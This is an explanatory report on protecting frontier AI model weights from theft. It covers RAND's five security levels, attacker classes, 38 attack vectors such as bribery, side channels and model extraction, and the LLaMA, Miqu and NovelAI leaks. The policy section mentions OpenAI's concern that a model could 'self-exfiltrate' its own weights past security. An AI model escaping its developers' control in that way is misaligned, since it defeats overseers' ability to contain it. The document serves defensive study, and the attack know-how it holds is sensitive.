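# Security levels for frontier AI model weights and the gap to state-proof protection

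## What model weights are and why their theft became a public concern

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and uses to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights, knowledge of the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model without going through the company that built it. Governments and developers now treat this possibility as both a commercial and a national security problem for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Since 2024, the common scale for measuring protection has been a five-level one from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. It grades a system by the class of attacker it could probably defeat. Several developers have also written their own security tiers.

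### How training produces a file

A large language model is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the chain multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and another learned number called a bias, and passes on a function of the sum. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that set out the five security levels, counts biases as weights too.

The weights start out more or less random. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips. A shorter second stage teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. After that the weights stay fixed, and running the model (inference) only reads them.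 Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, described the weights in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "just a very, very long series of numbers".

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI publicly released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as these learned numbers are called. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, so Moonshot evidently stores them in a compressed format. At two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. A 1.56-terabyte file fits on an ordinary external drive. Copying it takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and nearly five months at one megabit per second.

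Making the weights file costs far more than copying it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the price of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. (RAND also converts this into $0.0065 "per word", which must be a slip for a thousand words.) At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 prices, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them, because a developer has to pay for the whole training run before the model is useful, while someone with a copy pays only for the answers they want.

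### Why weights and not data or design

Besides the weights, a developer's secrets include the training data, the source code, the architecture (the layout of the model before training begins), and the methods that make training work well. RAND gives two reasons for prioritizing the weights.

Theft of model weights is a concern partly because the weights are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method used to train the model. Someone who steals only the training data still needs the chips and know-how to train a model, whereas the weights give a thief one that is already trained.

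Weights are also easier to defend than the architecture or training data. A transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or slow down than a few pages of text. Most staff and all customers need the model's answers, and hardly anyone needs unrestricted access to the full set of weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that gives out answers and resists copying. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and many researchers need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control over them.

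RAND's later work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), tried to adapt the weights framework to algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It found that such insights generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact. An insight may sit in code, in a chat message or in somebody's head, and a brief conversation can give it away. Protecting insights at the higher security levels therefore means restricting how researchers talk, travel and work, whereas much of the protection of weights consists of controlling a known set of machines.

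The methods used to build models are also worth stealing, because they help a thief build the next one. Stolen weights lose their advantage as rivals match their performance with less computing power. The same RAND report notes that, among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

### What a thief can do with a copy

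The developer of a closed model can see requests, refuse some of them and ban customers. A thief running a copy on private machines avoids these controls. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the model, but they offer little protection. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) judged that further training could "almost certainly" remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost, which is less than $780,000 for a model that cost $78 million. Anthropic therefore decided to classify its models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of whether the finished product would agree to help.

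According to RAND, a thief also needs the model's architecture and computing power. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. As an example of the computing power involved, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, on a page of compatible Dell hardware, lists a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips. A company or a well-funded criminal group could obtain one such server. Running thousands of copies of a model at once, or serving a large public, takes a data centre full of such servers, and few organisations outside governments and large firms could assemble that quietly. The thief also gains no staff or training data, so the theft alone does not make them a frontier developer.

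The effects of weight theft are permanent. The owner cannot change stolen weights like a stolen password without giving up the model, and no one can recall copies once they spread. At least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by the time RAND wrote its report.

### Some security vocabulary

Security engineers usually divide their aims into confidentiality (nobody unauthorised can read or copy the data), integrity (nobody unauthorised can change it) and availability (authorised people can use it). Weight theft is a failure of confidentiality, and it is easy to miss because the original stays in place. Nevo and Lahav told SecurityWeek that capable attackers can enter, copy the weights and leave without altering the file. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration.

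An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. RAND's list of attack vectors, the distinct ways an attacker can get closer to the weights, includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

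A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community yet knows about. The name refers to the number of days defenders have had to fix it. Prompt updating, the standard remedy for flawed software, does not protect against a zero-day, so a defender who expects attackers to have one must design the system so that compromising a single program does not expose the weights.

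An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. It is the simplest defence against remote attack, but it conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers reach the model over the internet. RAND's working assumptions include this need for online availability. An air gap can also be breached, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack vectors.

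### How the issue entered policy, 2023–2024

Companies always had a commercial reason to guard their models. The public reason developed in 2023, the year a language model from Meta leaked. That August, RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), referring to the Meta leak, said that the theft or leak of an AI model "isn't hypothetical".

By then the White House had already announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on 21 July 2023. Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system". In the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect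 insider threats, and store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text for that round, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), used the same wording on weights.

In July, these promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also didn't define "appropriately secure", so companies might have claimed in good faith to comply whether they could stop a foreign intelligence service or only casual hackers.

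Anthropic went further a week later with its policy of 19 September 2023, an early safety framework, which is a published document in which a developer ties the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require. The policy separated the risks of using a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one, for instance because a thief could use it to help produce weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not think that possession of its day's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. For the next tier of capability, it promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so "without significant expense". It also committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. The White House text had made no promise about specific classes of attacker. Anthropic consulted the researchers writing RAND's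 forthcoming report when it drew up the security measures. It has revised the policy many times since, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

The federal government moved from promises to mandatory reporting on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs. It required developers of the largest general-purpose models with potentially dangerous abilities to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. Until officials set more precise criteria, this requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The order did not set a minimum standard for protecting weights. President Trump revoked it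 in January 2025.

OpenAI published its own framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December. Under it, the company would harden its security against exfiltration by the time any model reached "high" risk, as measured before safeguards, and its security team would decide what measures were needed. The framework did not specify a class of attacker in advance, though one worked example mentions foreign disinformation groups. It also considered that a model might steal its own weights, and listed the ability to "self-exfiltrate" past the security in place at the time as one indicator of the highest risk category.

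RAND's interim report also came out in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published that December, reported that RAND had identified about 40 distinct attack vectors, with evidence that attackers were already using them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that protecting the weights took up almost half of his working time.

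Others interviewed for the same article thought the worry was overdone. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late", since capable weights were already free to download and people knew how to train more. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others, argued that there was still quite limited evidence that openly available weights posed extra risk compared with closed models or older technology. Nevo answered that the danger lay in future models, which could plausibly matter to national security within two years, and that the industry was not on track to protect them.

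The two sides were partly talking about different models. RAND excludes openly published models because guarding one copy of something anyone can download is pointless. But Falcon's objection still has some force. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) placed that freely available model just behind the best closed ones on many benchmarks. A thief gains only what a closed model can do beyond the best free one, so the case for expensive security depends on how much harm that extra capability could enable.

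RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced the release of the final report on 30 May 2024. RAND had interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors. It noted that developers' frameworks tied security to risk but did not yet define concrete plans for the security measures. It offered the five levels as a rough blueprint and said explicitly that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. With such a scale, an outsider can ask which attackers a company could stop, by what measures, and how much work remains, instead of asking whether its environment is "appropriately secure".

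## How the RAND scale was built from attackers and routes of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) built RAND's five levels in four steps. It sorted attacking operations into five classes, listed the attack vectors, estimated each class's chance of succeeding with each vector, and assigned defences to levels. The levels can be no more reliable than those estimates, which are mostly expert judgement.

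The team interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion puts the total at 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other posts, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies. Another six were government national security staff who specialise in information security, six were prominent people from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. So 18 worked, or had worked, for the kind of company that the scale would grade. They knew the systems, but those companies would also bear the cost of meeting a strict scale. Only six came from government, where most of the knowledge about top state operations presumably is.

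The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, mainly to find real cases that supported or contradicted what the experts told them. The work was influenced by, but not structured around, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST framework lets each organisation set its own security requirements, which RAND thought reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money. RAND preferred fixed levels for AI because companies can reach very different conclusions about what stops a given attacker, and the public would share the losses.

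### Five classes of attacking operation

An operational capacity class (OC) describes an operation rather than an organisation, so one intelligence agency can mount operations in several classes. Nevo and colleagues set an upper limit for each class in terms of people, time, money and starting position.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
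| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, with skills from hacking to spying and physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
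| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These are rough thresholds on a continuum. The class names are only examples of who might fall into each class, and an attacker whose resources don't match the name is classified by resources.

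The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker has already built. Security professionals often estimate an attack's difficulty by its price, for example $500,000 for a way to take over a web browser. RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, because a state that already owns such a tool can reuse it at little extra cost.

The two state classes, OC4 and OC5, differ mainly in priority. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year; RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers only the few operations that such a state cares about most. Whether a developer faces OC5 therefore depends on how badly a leading state wants its model, as well as on that state's capabilities.

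Insiders do not fit neatly on a single scale. Each class is defined as having all the capacities of the classes below it, but a disgruntled researcher with no budget is unlikely to have every capacity of a professional hacker. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore requires both sets of measures, so a company that can keep out a criminal gang but would not notice an employee stealing the weights does not meet SL3.

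The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A company whose own government is willing to use force or legal powers against it would find its weights much harder to protect than the scale implies.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

For the second step, the team collected attack vectors from the literature and from the experts. It listed a vector if it met any of three criteria: there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system, most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. Several attacks specific to AI qualified under the second criterion, and a few techniques of advanced states qualified under the third.

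Outsiders can't check that testimony, but leaving it out would probably have been worse. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list drawn only from published cases would be systematically too short.

The 38 vectors that passed fall into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Plain description |
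|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to make a machine carry out the attacker's commands |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Stealing, guessing or tricking people out of their passwords and keys |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Breaking the encryption, login or permission system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Going around the defences, through a wrongly configured server, a forgotten copy or a neglected second login |
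| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Attacking the software and hardware that run AI models, or reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap, tapping lines, or picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Reaching the machines in person, by methods from a false pretext to a military takeover |
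| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising the companies and projects that supply equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting people, or otherwise gaining influence over those with access |

The AI-specific group includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. Distillation doesn't require stealing the weights, but RAND included it because it set out to cover mimicry of the weights as well as theft. RAND left out attacks that matter to AI security but are unlikely to help a thief, such as corrupting a model's training data.

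### What a feasibility score means

Next, the experts scored every vector for each of the five classes. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts gave first estimates, commented on drafts, and then discussed the scores at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

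Each published score is what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a strict average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The team discarded opinions that documented cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times.

Each number rates the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only widely available protections, about what SL1 requires. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had it. An operation succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A 5 in the OC4 column therefore means that a state has more than an 80% chance of making that kind of progress against such a target, not of stealing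 a frontier model from a well-defended developer.

The score also reflects how willing the attacker is to use a route. States have troops trained to take far harder targets than a data centre, but military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5 because it would be enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. If a government valued a model enough to accept that, the score would rise even if the government's abilities stayed the same.

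Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's overall chance of success. A hypothetical attacker with a 2% chance per attempt, which is low in the band for a score of 1, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt.

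Real attempts are rarely independent. If the first attempt fails because the flaw it targets doesn't exist, the next 99 will fail for the same reason, and a defender who notices an attack may close off the route. The calculation applies best to many different attackers, or to one attacker who tries many different employees, and in those cases a low score is not very reassuring.

### From scores to levels

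The fourth step uses the scores to decide which defences each security level requires. A measure against a given attack vector is first required at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. A score of 1 means the attacker has at most a 20% chance of success, which counts as infeasible.

One vector in the category of running unauthorised code is exploiting flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the target organisation has not yet patched. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which between 2015 and 2018 used flaws identified in 2010–2012 and reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million. The scores from OC1 to OC5 are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Because even amateurs (OC1) score above 1, prompt updating is first required at SL1. The rule determines only where a defence first appears, and the required speed of updating increases at SL2 and again at SL3.

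Side-channel attacks, from the category of nontrivial access, infer information from what a machine gives off as it works, such as sound, radio signals or changes in power use. They qualified because spies have long used them. In one case, the CIA placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sound of a cipher machine. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker one step closer to the weights, and a side channel can leak a key that unlocks them. Many experts thought the signal carries too little information to leak a whole set of weights. The scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so protections against these attacks first appear at SL4.

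A small change in a score can therefore move a measure a whole level. If the experts' central score for side channels had been one point higher for OC3, every company aiming at SL3 would have needed some protection against side-channel attacks. Side channels were also one of the vectors on which the experts disagreed most.

Applying the threshold to all the scores that Nevo and colleagues published gives ten feasible vectors for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 (opportunistic professionals) to OC3 (syndicates and insiders), where the scores for bribery and extortion, for instance, rise from 1 to 4. Only military takeover is new at OC5, but the attacker's odds improve on other vectors. Twenty vectors, including all five human intelligence vectors, have the top score at OC5, up from nine at OC4.

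RAND singles out eight vectors that are probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for the two state classes, and suggests that many companies may not have them on their radar:

- backdoors that someone deliberately builds into the algorithms or products that control access
- model extraction, which means working out weights from a large number of a model's answers
- side-channel attacks
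- defeating locks, cameras and other physical access controls
- breaking into specially protected hardware
- armed break-in
- getting a chosen candidate hired
- gaining leverage over the organisation itself

The published scores contain nine vectors with a 1 in all three lower columns (OC1 to OC3), rather than eight. The ninth, military takeover, passes the threshold only at OC5, which probably explains the difference. The report's summary gives "about a dozen", which matches neither count. "Feasible" is also a generous description of five of the eight, which score only 2 for OC4, a 20% to 40% chance.

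Besides applying the rule, the team considered how measures work together and how many independent layers of defence a system needs. It revised each level's benchmark, the example set of minimum measures, over several rounds with the experts. The resulting benchmarks sometimes differ from what the scores alone would suggest. For example, finding and using a single zero-day scores 2 for OC2, but the requirement for two independent security layers, which RAND justifies partly by attackers' use of zero-days, starts only at SL3.

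### Why one strong defence does not make up for a weak one

RAND insists that strong protection in one category cannot make up for weak protection in another. Suppose a company has excellent software security, but a researcher leaves an extra copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who finds that copy can take it without having to defeat the company's software security. Extra copies score 5 for both classes of state attacker, so this is a realistic possibility. Similarly, spending more on software security does not protect against a bribed employee or an intruder in the building.

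This holds for routes that each lead to the weights on their own, but many of the 38 vectors are only steps, and an attacker may have to use several in sequence. A strong defence at one step can then stop an attacker who got through the previous one, and the higher levels rely on this when they require several independent layers. A developer has to show that every complete path has at least one strong defence, which a high average across the nine categories would not show.

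### The five definitions

Each security level matches the operational capacity class with the same number. The exact wording of the definitions matters because companies and governments now use the labels.

| Level | Operations | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "amateur attempts" (OC1) | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL2 | "most professional opportunistic efforts by attackers that execute moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" (OC2) | "can likely thwart" them |
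| SL3 | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL4 | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL5 | "most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" (OC5) | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them |

RAND expects that a system at SL4 would likely stop most ordinary state operations, but at SL5 it says only that there is a plausible case that the system would stop most top-priority ones. Even a developer with every SL5 measure in place could not claim that its weights are safe from a determined great power. RAND doesn't give a probability for "likely" at any level, and "most" allows for some successful attacks at SL2, SL4 and SL5.

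The definitions describe outcomes, while the benchmarks list the measures that the team estimated to be the minimum for achieving them. So far, it has been hard to test whether the measures deliver those outcomes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and the five definitions when they adapted the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026. They call the original grades weight security levels, or WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from the new insight levels.

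### Scores that may have aged

The scores estimate what was feasible in 2024. The team marked seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. One change came from AI itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and found that AI as of April 2026 had made such abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants with AI assistance still struggled, and it gave them no statistically significant benefit.

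This matters most for the left-hand columns of the score table. In 2024 an amateur scored 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors. If an agent now supplies the skill the amateur lacked, some of those scores are too low. Under the assignment rule, the matching defences would then belong at a lower level than the published one, and SL1 and SL2 as written may no longer stop the attackers they are defined against.

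There is a hint of such movement in the work on insights. In 2024, software supply chain compromise, which means tampering with outside code that a company builds into its own, scored 1 for OC1, the weakest class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, who rated it as feasible even for OC1. The comparison is loose because the experts were judging the theft of ideas rather than weights, and the team converted their yes-or-no ratings to the five-point scale. The agents that Sperisen's team tested can't explain the difference, because they didn't exist when the workshop took place.

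### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts' views varied relatively little on the four categories of conventional digital attack, and they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state classes. They differed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and nontrivial access to data or networks. Opinions were especially mixed on side channels and on direct access to large numbers of zero-days. An attacker with 50 zero-days calls for very different defences from one with two, so this disagreement affects the whole design of the upper levels.

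Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks are. Their views on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, but the published scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 don't show this spread. A middling score could mean that experts agreed an attack has middling odds, or that some thought it trivial and others impossible, and a defender would want to know which.

The experts' views on defences followed the same pattern. RAND reports significant agreement on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 the experts disagreed about details, such as whether to set the bar a little higher or lower, or to add or drop a few measures. Their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that the upper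 levels waste a great deal of money, and the second that even SL5's cautious claim of protection is too strong. The published scale is a compromise between these views, and its upper levels should be given less weight than its lower ones.

Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture caused the most controversy. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that tighter software interfaces could ease the dispute by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. The experts also argued heatedly about output rate limits, which cap how much data can leave a system per second. Supporters called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents called them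 ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

Experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which contributed most to security. The benchmarks are therefore more useful as checklists than as guides to what a company with a limited budget should buy first. The experts did overwhelmingly support two priorities. One was modern, well-run security infrastructure, without which a security team can't see or control what happens on its network. The other was confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host machine during processing. The experts considered it feasible in the near term, although it was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

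## Known leaks of model weights and how each happened

Real leaks offer a check on the experts' estimates, but few are public. RAND wrote that one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA, from March 2023, and on a Mistral model that surfaced as "Miqu" in January 2024. Both leaks apparently came from complete copies of the weights that Meta and Mistral had given to outsiders. An image model from the company NovelAI had leaked earlier, in October 2022, and NovelAI blamed a break-in.

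### LLaMA, March 2023

In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta reviewed each application individually. Successful applicants got a personal download link and could keep the files on their own machines.

On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. Torrents let people copy files from each other's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta had been taking applications for only a week, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy told The Verge that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak when asked for Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks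 Online*. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta's statement does not make clear whether the leaker was a genuine researcher or someone who had obtained a link by deception.

According to Shawn Presser's *llama-dl* (2023), the leaker carelessly left their own download link among the files in the LLaMA torrent. The link still worked, and Presser publicised it. Meta then closed it, but about 75 minutes after noting the closure, Presser had copied all the files to another host. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that someone also proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's own GitHub page, as a joke mocking the application process.

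In a copyright notice dated 20 March, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove Presser's repository. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, the original and its copies. Presser's repository held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. Removing it made LLaMA harder to find but deleted no existing copies, and the torrent kept running.

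The models' size did little to slow their spread. At two bytes per parameter, all four together take up about 230 gigabytes, roughly a seventh of the Kimi K3 download. Running them was harder. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware for the largest version. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users adapted the models to run on ordinary machines. It also notes the irony that people with bad intentions could use the leaked weights freely, while Stanford researchers who had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA held back their own weights until they had talked to Meta.

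The closest match for this route in RAND's scheme is an additional, less secure copy, which RAND classes as a way of bypassing the primary security system. Even SL1 expects staff to keep sensitive data on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud accounts. If Meta had applied that rule to LLaMA's weights, it could not have sent out download links. A developer that wants outsiders to work closely with a model but not take a copy needs SL3, where authorised users reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and no more than 20 people can make copies.

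US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley raised much the same alternative in a letter to Meta that June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked whether the company had considered letting researchers query a model on its own servers or work in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. They also asked how many people it had approved and how it had vetted them. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

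RAND acknowledges that the SL3 rules would exclude many existing research methods, including popular tools for studying how a model works internally, because these methods need full access to the weights. Such restrictions would have prevented the leak, but Meta would have lost some of the outside research it wanted to encourage.

### Miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users soon suspected a connection with Mistral, a French AI developer, because the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's own models. In most early tests, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly available model, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder.

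Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and "distributed quite openly" to a few customers. Mistral does not seem to have asked Hugging Face to take the files down. Mensch apparently just left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The model's age and its origin in Llama 2, which was already free to download, probably explain both Mistral's relaxed response and RAND's use of the word "arguably".

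The leaked copy was quantised, meaning each weight took up fewer bits than in the original. This makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, but somewhat less accurate. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight, compared with 140 at 16 bits. A thief can therefore get most of a model's value from a much smaller file, and RAND advises developers to assume four-bit weights when they calculate how long a theft would take.

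Mensch said the copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. Like LLaMA's personal download links, a watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but it can't recover the files. The risk of being caught may deter some people, though it evidently didn't deter this employee.

The closest match among RAND's attack vectors is "vendors with access to information", in the supply chain category, although the company involved was a customer. The leaker was also an insider, but at that company rather than at Mistral. At SL2 a developer reviews the security of its vendors and suppliers, which would probably not have stopped an employee who was allowed to handle the files. SL3 is the lowest level that addresses the problem properly, because it is the first designed to stop insiders and it requires any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to match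 the developer's own security. A developer that gives customers the weights would have to hold those customers to the same standard.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI sells tools for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022 it said that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories, and the weights of its image model began to circulate along with its source code. NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on anime-style art.

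Hobbyists trained the stolen model further and merged its weights with those of other models. The results spread so widely that most anime-style models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 came to contain some of NovelAI's work. Merging makes a leak even harder to reverse, because the merged model is a new file with a new name that a search for exact copies of the original will miss. GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice from NovelAI dated 30 November, nearly two months after the leak. Before disabling anything, GitHub gave owners of affected repositories a chance to make changes.

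RAND does not count this case, presumably because its report covers large language models and similar systems, and a specialised image generator was not among the most capable models of its time. It is still the only one of the three cases that resembles a typical hack.

It is unclear how the intruder got in. A stolen login would fall under RAND's category of compromising existing credentials, while weights left in a poorly protected repository would count as an additional, less secure copy. SL2 includes measures against both. Staff must use a physical security key to reach the weights or any code with access to them, the weights must stay encrypted on servers with their own access controls, and the company must either block stray copies or search for them regularly. A small company could take most of these measures.

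### Leaks and break-ins that did not expose weights

News reports of a "leak" at an AI company often concern something other than weights. Anthropic had three such incidents in the spring of 2026.

In March, a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a new model, Mythos, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The leak exposed information about the model, not its weights. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). That code controls how the tool works with a model but does not contain the model itself. The "theft" in the OECD's title refers to distillation, which does not copy the weights either. Users cloned the code more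 than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns, The Decoder reported, so Anthropic, like Meta, failed to stop its leaked files from spreading.

Mistakes like this are common. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, over 11% of which involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing its own information. Frontier model weights are harder to publish by accident because they are so large, but size is not a complete safeguard. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than 20 times the size of Kimi K3, through an access token that covered more files than its creator intended.

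The third incident was a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's environment, which Anthropic said in April 2026 it was investigating. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security firm Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and said "It was bound to happen". The weak point was a partner, as it was with Miqu, but unauthorised access is easier to contain than leaked weights because a developer can close an account or cut off a vendor.

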